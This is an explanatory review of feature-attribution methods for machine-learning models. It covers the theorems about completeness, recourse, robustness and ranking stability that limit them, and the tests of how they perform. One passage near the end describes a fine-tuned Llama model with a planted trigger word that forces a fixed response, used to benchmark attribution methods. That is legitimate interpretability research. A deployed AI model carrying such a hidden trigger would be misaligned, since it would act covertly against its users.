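- Specificity is the probability that the user answers "lowers" when more income does lower the score, again taking the model for which it is lowest.

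A user who ignores the attributions and answers "raises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two numbers add up to 1 for every blind guess, and to 2 for a perfect rule. According to the theorem, they add up to at most 1 for any rule that uses only complete and linear attributions.

The theorem assumes a weaker form of linearity than Shapley's axiom. It concerns only additive models, g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …, and requires each feature to get the attribution it would have if its own term were the whole model. The proportional rule for two players violates Shapley's linearity but satisfies this version, so the theorem still applies if a critic of linearity adopts that rule.

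The proof also assumes that at least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about. It further assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's outputs outside this neighbourhood can change freely while its behaviour inside stays the same. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption.

### How the proof works

With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which must equal f(x) minus the baseline output. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare two models:

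- A(x) = x
- B(x) = 2x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.75)

B rises from 0 to 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.75, then falls and reaches 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

The general construction similarly takes any model with the behaviour in question and changes it only away from x, so that the baseline output takes whatever value is needed. Since f(x) stays the same, this can produce any attribution. For every number c, there is therefore one model with attribution c whose output rises with the feature near x and another whose output falls.

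Suppose the user's rule returns "raises" with probability p given c. The answer is right with probability p for the rising model and 1 − p for the falling one. Sensitivity is therefore at most p and specificity at most 1 − p, so their sum is at most 1. For models with several features, the proof uses additive models, where linearity reduces each feature to the one-feature case.

The argument also applies to spurious features. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so its only feature gets an attribution of zero, although the slope at x = 1 is about −3.1. A user who took zero to mean that the model ignores the feature would be wrong.

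### How often the sign is wrong

Attributions can mislead in the same way even for simple curves. The model f(x) = 0.75x² − x falls until x = 2/3 and rises afterwards. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the attribution is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. But the slope, 1.5x − 1, is +0.5 at the input. A user who wants a higher output might lower x because the attribution is negative, but this would reduce the output unless x fell below 1/3.

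Bilodeau and colleagues also found that, for polynomials with random coefficients, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. This result assumes a baseline distribution whose values average zero and whose nth powers average between 1/2 and 1, where n is the degree of the polynomial. The example above, with its fixed baseline of 0, does not meet these conditions.

The conditions make a large difference. Suppose a model has the form ax² + bx, with a and b drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the input is 1. If the baseline is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the attribution is b and the slope at the input is 2a + b, so their signs differ in 3/8 of cases. If the baseline is always 0, the attribution is a + b, and the signs differ in only 1/8 of cases. A user who knew that the model came from this family could learn a good deal about the sign of the slope from the sign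 of the attribution.

The sign of an attribution can be misread even when the model is linear. The attribution is the slope times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline, so if the baseline is average income, an applicant with below-average income gets a negative attribution exactly when more income would help.

### Tests on trained networks

The models in the proof are contrived, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, then measured how well attributions answered questions about recourse and spurious features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients almost always performed near chance. Plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did better on the tabular data.

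These results make it harder to dismiss the theorem as a worst case that never arises in practice. They also show that a method outside the theorem's scope is not necessarily better. The theorem does not cover the three other methods, because none of them is complete, but they did better only some of the time.

### Starting from the task

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then solving it by running the model. In a poster on the work, they call understanding a model "not well defined without a concrete downstream task". For example, to find out how income affects an applicant's score, one can evaluate the model at many nearby inputs that differ in income and compare the outputs. They prove that this brute-force approach can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In their example, it takes about 20,000 evaluations.

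That takes little compute for a credit-scoring model but a lot for a large language model, and each new question needs new evaluations. Lack of access is a bigger obstacle for many people who receive explanations. A rejected applicant usually cannot run the lender's model, so the remedy mainly helps developers and auditors.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make the task part of the definition of a good explanation. They specify the actions a person can take, the unknown facts that matter, the payoff for each combination, and how likely each fact is. The value of an explanation is the improvement in expected payoff it makes possible.

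In one example from Guo and colleagues, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy if the patient has the disease, 0 for a biopsy if the patient doesn't, and 0.5 for no biopsy. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimated that an ideal decision-maker with all the patient's information would gain about 0.12 over one who treated every patient alike, so no explanation can raise the payoff by more than that. On their own, SHAP and LIME explanations conveyed less about the disease than examples of similar patients did, and all three fell well short of 0.12.

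They also prove that an explanation computed from a patient's features and the model's prediction has no value to an ideal decision-maker who already has both. If it has any value, it must come from helping real people use information they would otherwise miss. Axioms about the attributions cannot establish whether an explanation does this, because it depends on the people as well as the attributions.

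In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) apply the advice to the internal components of language models. They train a score for each component. Each training step keeps a random number of the highest-scoring components, mixes values from a different input into the rest, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original behaviour. The user chooses the loss that training minimises. The method is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem does not apply to it.

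The method scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark tests whether the top-ranked components preserve a model's behaviour. This is good evidence for optimising the task directly, but the benchmark's task is close to the one the scores were trained for, so the result is weak evidence of how useful they would be for other questions.

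### What the theorem leaves open

Sensitivity and specificity are both defined by the least favourable model. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in a rich class, but it does not show that most attributions mislead. The decision-theoretic approach can treat the user's choice between "raises" and "lowers" as a decision task in which the model's behaviour is unknown, but the user must then say how likely each possible model is. For the quadratics with a baseline of 0, the sign of the attribution is right 7/8 of the time, so it has value for this task. That value depends on prior knowledge about the model, which completeness and linearity do not supply.

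Taimeskhanov and Garreau similarly read the theorem as showing that one can conclude little from an attribution when the assumptions are too general. Their own result shows that attributions do follow the gradient for nearly linear models. But dropping completeness, as they do, does not solve the problem by itself. One of their constructions gives each feature the model's average output over all values of the other features. If the model is 0.75x² − x and depends only on x, the attribution at x = 1 is the output, −0.25, which again has the wrong sign.

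The result also depends on the baseline assumption. If the baseline in this example is 0.9 instead of 0, the attribution is −0.25 − (−0.2925) = 0.0425, which has the right sign. Changing the model far from x cannot affect an attribution that compares x only with nearby points. But someone has to know how close the baseline must be, and a baseline chosen for this purpose no longer represents an average applicant or a blank image.

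### The reply that attributions answer a different question

A defender of SHAP can object that its attributions divide the difference between an output and a baseline output among the features, and were never meant to predict what happens when a feature changes. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) contrasts such attributions with counterfactual explanations, which identify an input that gets a different decision and so have no total to divide.

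In the quadratic example, the objection is correct but limited. The attribution of −0.25 is the true change in output between 0 and 1, and the slope of +0.5 is the true rate of change at 1. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods can be understood in this way. Each fits a simple linear model to the original model in some neighbourhood of the input, but the methods use different neighbourhoods and measure error differently. SmoothGrad uses points scattered around the input, Integrated Gradients uses the line from the baseline to the input, and Kernel SHAP uses versions of the input with some features switched off.

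Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the gap between the model and the best simple model. That gap is large for a complicated model, so asking for the best explanation makes sense only if we say where it should be accurate.

They illustrated this with a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from demographic, economic and health data. They altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change being better. Integrated Gradients, Kernel SHAP and LIME were among the best when features were set to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad were best when noise was added. This helps explain why gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did better in the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues,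 which concerned behaviour near the input. LIME's better results in those tests fit this pattern less neatly.

Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods on the principle that if the model is simple, the explanation should recover it. For the model 3x at x = 2, the gradient is 3, which recovers the model, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 6. They therefore recommend gradients, SmoothGrad or a similar method for continuous data, or a version of Integrated Gradients that no longer multiplies by the input. That version would give 3 but lose completeness. The principle already assumes that an explanation should describe the model's slope, so someone who wants to divide the output of 6 among the features has no reason to accept it.

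The objection also leaves defenders to explain who needs to know how a difference in output divides among the features. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics such as the mean, which summarise something complicated in a few numbers. A statistic is useful in practice only if it clearly relates to an ordinary question. A counterfactual explanation does, because it answers the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Bordt et al. argue that many feature attributions have no such clear relation to an ordinary question.

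Bordt and colleagues describe two ways to show that a formula captures an informal idea. One is to derive it from properties that any version of the idea should have, as uniqueness theorems do. The other is to show that independent attempts to formalise the idea give equivalent results, as happened with several definitions of computability. Attribution methods diverge instead, and Bordt and colleagues infer that they cannot all be formalising one idea of importance. This is a fair criticism of the word "importance", but each method may still have a meaning of its own. Han and colleagues give each of the eight methods a fairly precise meaning, though few users would recognise it as what they wanted to know.

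Researchers can sometimes choose a baseline that suits the question. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) computes SHAP values against a distribution of counterfactual inputs and adds the direction in which each feature should change. The result still satisfies SHAP's usual properties, but the choice of baseline and the added directions are what make it more relevant to recourse.

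### How much one explanation can rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether attributions can answer a specific question about a model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation reveals anything substantial about the model. They start with the set of models the user considers possible, keep those that match the explained model's output at x, and then keep those that would also produce the same explanation. An explanation is informative if the last step makes the set less complex.

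The complexity of a set of models is measured here by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well models in the set can fit random labels at randomly chosen inputs. Ruling out a few odd models is not enough to reduce it. The definition also excludes explanations that only repeat the model's output, which are perfectly faithful to the model but give the user no new information.

By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable and bounded. Any such model can be given the required gradient at x by changing it only in a tiny region around x, which leaves its outputs at the sampled inputs unchanged. Günther and colleagues prove the same for SHAP and decision trees of unlimited depth. This is more surprising because SHAP uses the model's outputs across much of the input space, but the SHAP values at x depend only on the model's average output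 and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep tree can fit the random labels in leaves small enough to avoid those inputs and still produce the required SHAP values.

SHAP becomes informative if the depth of the tree is limited, and the proof relies on completeness. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output, so they reveal the average output, and a shallow tree does not have enough leaves to match that average and also fit every pattern of labels. Completeness makes the attributions informative here because it ties them to the model's outputs at other inputs, which is also why it prevents them from revealing the model's local behaviour in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

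A method can therefore meet one standard and fail the other. A gradient gives the exact slope at x, but Günther and colleagues count it as uninformative for a rich class because it does not constrain the output at any other point. They go too far when they call current local explanations "meaningless" unless the provider vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability, because a gradient is still useful to someone who only wants the slope at x. But recourse involves a change of some size, such as a raise of £1,000, and the slope at one point cannot guarantee the effect of even a small step unless the user knows that the slope changes slowly.

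Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that an explanation need only account for one decision. They reply that explanation methods also evaluate the model at other inputs, so their results necessarily carry information about it, and that a method has to be judged by how its explanations relate to one another. This reply is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know how the model treats people in general, but less so for an applicant who cares about one case. Günther and colleagues' definition also only determines whether an explanation is informative. An informative explanation may reveal very little, and they leave measuring how much to future work.

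One remedy they propose is for a provider to report the gradient at x with a guarantee, which consists of a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. They prove that this makes gradients informative for any differentiable model whose slope has a known maximum. The nearest input with a different decision is informative even without such a limit, because every closer input must get the same decision. Most software, however, returns a nearby input with a different decision without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. Another limitation is that no attribution method can always be both stable under small changes to the input and a reliable guide to recourse.

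## Requirements that no attribution method can meet together

Researchers have proved several conflicts between requirements, including the one between stability and recourse. Amgoud and Cooper proved a theorem of this kind about counterfactual explanations. The random-guessing theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not concern requirements that contradict one another.

### Completeness against the local slope

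Networks that use ReLU are piecewise linear. They divide the inputs into regions, and inside each region the output is a linear function w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider two properties of attributions for such models:

- Weak dependence: within a region, the attributions depend only on that region's w and b, so every input in the region gets the same ones.
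- Completeness, in a broader sense than usual: some fixed formula recovers the output from the attributions and the input. Adding up the attributions is one such formula.

The plain gradient has weak dependence because it equals w throughout the region, but it contains no information about b. For example, the one-feature models 2x + 1 and 2x + 3 both have a gradient of 2, although they output 3 and 5 at x = 1.

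In the general proof, the linear function in a region has D + 1 parameters, where D is the number of features, but an attribution method returns only D scores. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that two different linear functions must share the same scores. No formula can recover the output of both from those scores, because the functions differ somewhere in the region. A similar argument applies to completeness relative to a baseline.

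The counting argument works only if the scores must also change continuously with the parameters. Otherwise, a contrived method could interleave the digits of a weight and the constant into a single score, from which a formula could recover both. No practical method does this, so the exception matters little.

The conflict disappears in two special cases. If the input and the baseline lie in the same region, the constant cancels when we subtract one output from the other. If a ReLU network has no constants, its output equals the gradient times the input.

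Integrated Gradients is complete, so it cannot have weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a model that outputs x₁ + 3x₂ when neither feature exceeds 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both do. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are:

| Input | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three inputs, raising x₁ has three times the effect of raising x₂, so Srinivas and Fleuret find the first two rows counter-intuitive. The scores in those rows are reasonable as shares of the total, since x₂ contributes more on the way to (1, 1) and x₁ contributes more after that. The theorem shows that one list of scores cannot in general capture "importance" both as the effect of raising an input and as its share of the total.

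Their way out is a longer list. They give attributions to the constants inside the network, called biases, as well as to the features. For a ReLU network,

f(x) = Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ,

where the second sum runs over all the biases. The full gradient consists of the gradient for each feature and the term for each bias. Take the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2, where the gradient is zero, the full gradient credits the whole output to the first bias. At x = 0.5, the feature contributes 0.5 and the two biases contribute 1 and −1, which add up to the output of 0.5. The full gradient stays the same throughout each region, and the method needs no baseline.

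The full gradient violates implementation invariance because it depends on the bias terms, which can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, one network might add 1 where another adds 3 and then subtracts 2. The full gradient also contains too many numbers for anyone to read, so for images Srinivas and Fleuret combine them into a map with one score per pixel, called FullGrad. They acknowledge that this brings the conflict back. The best way to combine the terms also depends on the task. Ignoring their signs helped in the two main tests, but keeping the signs worked much better for finding which pixels to remove to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3.

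### Advice that has to jump

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) uses an example from van Erven's struggle to get a transport card for the Dutch railways. A website rejects profile pictures with too little contrast, which its software measures as the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background.

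To simplify the example, let x be the background's brightness minus the person's, in units that make the software accept a picture when x² is at least 1. Suppose the user can change only the background, by at most 1.5. A rejected picture has an x between −1 and 1, and the options depend on where it lies:

- Below −0.5, only darkening the background works, because x = 1 is out of reach.
- From −0.5 to 0.5, darkening and lightening both work.
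- Above 0.5, only lightening works.

Fokkema and colleagues call an attribution method recourse sensitive if its attributions point towards a good enough outcome whenever the user can reach one. This requirement is lenient because an attribution can have any size and point in any direction that works, and it can be anything if no direction works. They call a method robust if its attributions change continuously with the input, which reflects the idea that similar people should get similar advice.

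No attribution method can be continuous here and always point in a direction that works. The attribution must be negative at x = −0.75 and positive at x = 0.75, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere between them. It cannot be zero where only one direction works, so it must be zero somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5, where moving in either direction would work for the user but the attribution indicates neither.

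The general theorem covers any measure of success that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, except trivial ones that a user always or never satisfies. For each such measure, some continuous model produces the conflict, and that model can be as simple as a single squared feature.

Existing methods fail in different ways. For the model x², SmoothGrad gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0 even though moving in either direction would raise the output. Fokkema and colleagues applied several methods to a picture whose person and background were equally bright. The gradient methods gave every pixel zero, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative value, and one version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive value. None of these attributions helps the user, because changing all the pixels by the same amount leaves the contrast unchanged.

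Counterfactual explanations that return the nearest successful input are always recourse sensitive, so they must sometimes change abruptly when the input changes only slightly. If a model rejects every input inside a circle, two applicants on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice about the shortest way out, however close together they are.

Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness rather than recourse, which seems right because both applicants can succeed by following the advice they get. But they warn against dismissing the jumps as rare, because although few people are exactly at the centre, everyone near it has a close neighbour who gets very different advice.

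They also prove that the conflict does not arise when the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. Each rejected input then has a single nearest accepted input, which changes continuously as the rejected one moves. This covers linear classifiers and models that accept only the inputs inside a circle. For more general goals, the advice is continuous wherever the nearest good outcome is unique, provided that the set of good outcomes changes gradually with the input.

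If users can change only one feature at a time, Fokkema and colleagues give an exact condition for when both requirements can be met. It must be possible to choose a direction that works for every input that needs one, so that groups with different directions never touch. In the picture example, this depends on how far the user can change the picture. If the limit is below 1, no allowed change works for pictures near the middle, and these pictures separate the group that should darken from the group that should lighten. If the limit is 2 or more, lightening works for everyone. The requirements conflict only for limits in between.

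Another response is to change the form of the explanation. A method could list every direction that works, so that the advice goes from "darken" to "darken or lighten" to "lighten". The list still changes, but close neighbours always share an option. A method could also use more abstract features. "Increase the contrast" is correct for every rejected picture, but the user has to work out how to do it.

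### Rankings that change after retraining

The input can stay the same and an explanation can still change, because someone retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by their overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values across a data set. They state three requirements:

- Faithfulness: if a model gives one feature a higher attribution than another, the ranking puts it higher.
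- Stability: the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce.
- Decisiveness: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. Caraker and colleagues call this completeness, but it has nothing to do with the axiom of that name.

The two coins that always land the same way illustrate the conflict. A model that outputs the first coin and a model that outputs the second are equally accurate, so training could produce either. Marginal SHAP values rank the first coin higher in the first model and the second coin higher in the second. Caraker and colleagues say that a class of models has the Rashomon property if, for any two features in a correlated group, it contains models that rank them in opposite orders.

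The proof is short. A decisive ranking must put one coin on top, say the first. Stability requires the same ranking for both models. But the second model gives more credit to the second coin, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

The requirements conflict even without decisiveness. A ranking faithful to one model must put the first coin on top, and a ranking faithful to the other must put the second there, so a tie violates faithfulness to both. A tie avoids the conflict only if faithfulness is weakened to mean that the ranking never reverses a model's order. Caraker and colleagues switch to this weaker meaning when they assess remedies.

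The result looks like Arrow's theorem, with models as voters and features as candidates. In an appendix, Caraker and colleagues try to derive both from one general theorem and conclude that any such theorem would be trivial. Stability requires the same ranking for every model, so the ranking obviously cannot match all the models if they rank features differently. Arrow's result is much deeper because he let the collective ranking depend on every voter's preferences and still proved a conflict.

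### What the computer-checked proof covers

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. This also exposed two contradictions in an early version of their assumptions. The main theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, but several other results depend on assumptions about how models behave.

One of these results concerns gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Once a tree has used one of two correlated features, the other has less left to explain. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), presents this as the main reason credit concentrates on whichever feature the trees used first.

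Caraker and colleagues derive a formula for the size of the effect. If the correlation is ρ, the feature that comes first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other. For a correlation of 0.9 the formula gives 5.3, but when they counted how often real trees used each feature, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The derivation assumes that a feature's attribution is proportional to this count, which was only roughly true in their tests. Lean guarantees that the formula follows from the assumptions, but it cannot show that the assumptions fit real models. The proof that averaging produces exact ties relies on similar assumptions.

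### How common the instability is

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets. On each, they trained 20 models with XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, changing only the random seed. They called a data set unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. By this standard, 52 data sets (68%) were unstable.

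A data set counts if it has even one qualifying pair, so the figure does not mean that most of a typical ranking is arbitrary. Data sets with more features also have more pairs that could qualify, and the rate was 35% for those with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will detect a pair with a true rate of 10% only about a third of the time. But chance can also raise the figure, since a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and a data set may contain hundreds of correlated pairs.

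Correlated features can still have a stable ranking. In a breast cancer data set, two measurements of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. A real loan data set had no unstable pairs, although its most correlated pair had a correlation of 0.86.

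Some of the instability in the breast cancer data came from how Caraker and colleagues split the data. At first, each model had its own training and test patients, and 162 of the 435 pairs were unstable. When all the models shared the same patients, the number fell to 102.

A change of rank can also be trivial. The two measurements of cell size had average SHAP values of 0.940 and 0.901, so a small shift was enough to reverse their order. Reporting the values would show that the two features are nearly equal, which a ranking hides.

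Rankings matter more when someone acts on the top entry. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, the top reason for 43% of the rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional attributions do not solve the problem when the correlated features have equal effects. But conditional attributions do solve it for the identical coins, which get equal credit under both models, and they reduce it when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose two normally distributed features have an average of 0, equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, and the model outputs the first. When both features are 1, the conditional attributions are 0.55 and 0.45, while the marginal ones are 1 and 0. If the model outputs the second feature instead, both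 pairs swap, so each conditional value changes by 0.1 and each marginal value by 1. Caraker and colleagues' experiment on this point is weak evidence because it used a SHAP setting that, as they acknowledge, does not compute conditional values exactly.

### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains many models, averages each feature's attribution across them, and reports a tie when the averages are too close to separate. Because two averages are almost never exactly equal, a statistical test counts the features as tied if their averages differ by less than about twice the standard error of the difference. A tie can therefore mean that the features are equally important or only that there were too few models to tell them apart.

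Averaging worked well on simulated data, where features with a correlation of 0.9 swapped places 19% of the time in rankings from single models and 4% in rankings from averages of 25 models. It worked less well for the two measurements of cell size, where averages of 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no disagreement for averages of 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so this result provides little evidence. Their formula suggests that this pair needs averages of about 120 models to reduce the rate to 5%.

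Averaging also changes what the ranking describes. The average shows which features the training procedure tends to rely on, but a rejected applicant's decision came from one model. If that model relied on income and ignored the debt ratio, ranking them as tied describes the decision poorly, even if a retrained model would do the opposite. For tasks such as debugging a model already in use, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's SHAP values next to the average, with a warning that the order may change after retraining.

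## How attribution methods that satisfy axioms fare in tests and in use

A proof that an attribution method satisfies an axiom is about the method's formula, so it does not show that the results match what a trained network does or help the people who read them. Researchers have tested both, and so far satisfying the axioms has been a poor predictor of how well a method does. In a 2025 test with a trigger word planted in a language model, for example, Integrated Gradients came last and a method that violates completeness came first.

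### Replacing a network's weights with random numbers

In the best-known early test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared each method's new map of important pixels with the original. They also compared maps for networks trained on correct labels with maps for networks trained on shuffled labels.

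Plain gradients changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, hardly changed, and its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the measure. A bird in one photograph remained recognisable in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions, ignoring sign, stayed similar. But when the ranking took sign into account, the rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

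Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients replied to an early version of this work in *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018). They traced part of the similarity to the test, which ignored signs and counted black pixels. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, these pixels get zero attribution whatever the weights are, and so many shared zeros push the correlation towards 1. Without those pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. The rest of the similarity came from the formula, which multiplies the average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so bright pixels tend to get large scores from any network. Even with random gradients, two such maps had a correlation of 0.42.

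That multiplication also makes Integrated Gradients complete. Plain gradients omit the multiplication, which helps them pass the test. Because Integrated Gradients is complete, its attributions added up to less and less as the network's score for the original label collapsed, which was one warning sign. But software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which hides the total.

Later papers questioned the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that when a picture contains a single object, a random network may highlight that object because nothing else is there. They built tasks with known answers, such as pairs of photographs where only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both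 passed the test on these tasks, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise get excellent scores on the randomisation test, because two unrelated noise maps never look alike. They also argued that a good explanation should not change completely when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, no choice of weights in the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so the dummy axiom requires the pixel's attribution to be zero both before and after randomisation. A method whose map changed everywhere would do well on the test by violating the axiom. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than Integrated Gradients on the randomisation test but much better on a test that replaced parts of the image with a blurred copy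 and recorded the effect on the output.

Researchers still use the randomisation test, mostly as a minimum check. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies it to a weather model, says that passing is necessary but not enough to establish scientific validity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections of Binder and colleagues and keeps the test as a supplement to others. The result still depends on the measure used. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to its randomised version, which suggests almost no change, but the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce.

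### How often methods disagree and how people choose

Besides the interviews with practitioners described in the introduction, Krishna and colleagues measured how much six methods disagreed on models trained on four data sets. Having uniqueness theorems did not make two methods agree more. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, the word rankings from Integrated Gradients were closer to those of the other gradient methods than to those of Kernel SHAP. On the same task, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. The strongest and weakest agreement both occurred on photographs. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

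Completeness fixes the sum of the attribution values, but practitioners mostly look at properties that the sum does not determine. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 24 said that values from different methods were not directly comparable. They looked instead at the top features, their order and the signs of their values.

In the online study, participants compared pairs of explanations for a network's prediction that a criminal defendant was at high risk of reoffending. For each pair of methods, Krishna and colleagues picked the defendant whose two explanations had the most similar rankings. In 68% of the responses, participants still said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Participants who saw a disagreement chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was an option, and gradient times input only 7% of the time.

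Axioms played a part in some of these choices. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and one participant called Integrated Gradients "more rigorous" than SmoothGrad because of "the paper and axioms". The study may have encouraged this answer, since its introductory page described Integrated Gradients as a modification of the gradient that satisfies two axioms and mentioned no axioms for the other methods. Participants who chose Kernel SHAP said that it suited tabular data (36%) or was familiar (25%) more often than they said it was a better algorithm (14%).

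In the answers that Krishna and colleagues quote, participants treat axioms as a mark of quality, but none explains why a particular axiom matters for the task. One participant did choose by task, saying it depended on whether they wanted to compare with a baseline individual or explain the model's local behaviour. The finding that 86% had no principled way to resolve disagreements at work rests on only 14 people. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two used a metric of faithfulness.

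*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This may make the explanations less confusing for practitioners, but it changes the model to suit the explanations.

The evidence on whether explanations improve people's work is discouraging. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists understood interpretability tools poorly and could not use them effectively for debugging. They also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. Neither finding isolates the effect of an axiom, which would require giving people explanations that differ in whether they satisfy it and comparing the decisions they make.

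### Tests with a planted answer

A more direct test is to build a model whose workings are known and check whether each method recovers them. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama language model to give one fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, then measured how much of the attribution each method placed on that word.

| Method | Complete in theory? | Score for the trigger word (1 is best) |
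|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | No | 1.00 |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling orders | Yes | 0.67 |
| LIME | No | 0.37 |
| Kernel SHAP | Yes | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.04 |

The axioms don't guarantee a better result, because the model ignores the other words only while the trigger is present. Without the trigger, it answers the prompt normally and the other words matter again. The dummy axiom therefore doesn't require those words to get zero, and completeness doesn't require the trigger to get all the credit. Shapley values average over many prompts with the trigger missing. Integrated Gradients uses blends of a word and a blank, which correspond to no text, and Lee and colleagues suggest this as the reason for its poor score.

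The task also suits the highest-scoring method, which removes one word at a time from the full prompt, because the trigger stays in place unless it is the word removed. If the prompt contained the trigger twice, removing either copy would presumably change nothing, and the method would give both copies an attribution of zero. On a second version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, the methods ranked in the same order, but none scored above 0.08.

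Lee and colleagues also built small networks by hand, and the methods that satisfy axioms did better on these. Integrated Gradients made no errors on networks that computed a logical AND or OR, or on one in which a feature's weight depended on another feature. It did worse when one feature cancelled another, because the cancellation made the gradient zero. Its error in that case was 0.175, compared with 0.055 for Shapley sampling. On ordinary networks trained on the same task, the two methods had similar errors, 0.060 and 0.068.

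Theorems about a formula do not protect users from errors in the software that computes it. Approximation can matter more than the choice of axioms. Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, but on the AND network Kernel SHAP had an error of 0.355 and Shapley sampling 0.010. Programming errors matter too. DeepLIFT should have given zero to features that could not affect a classifier's output, but the version in Captum, a popular software library, had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step in the wrong place, and correcting it brought the error to zero.

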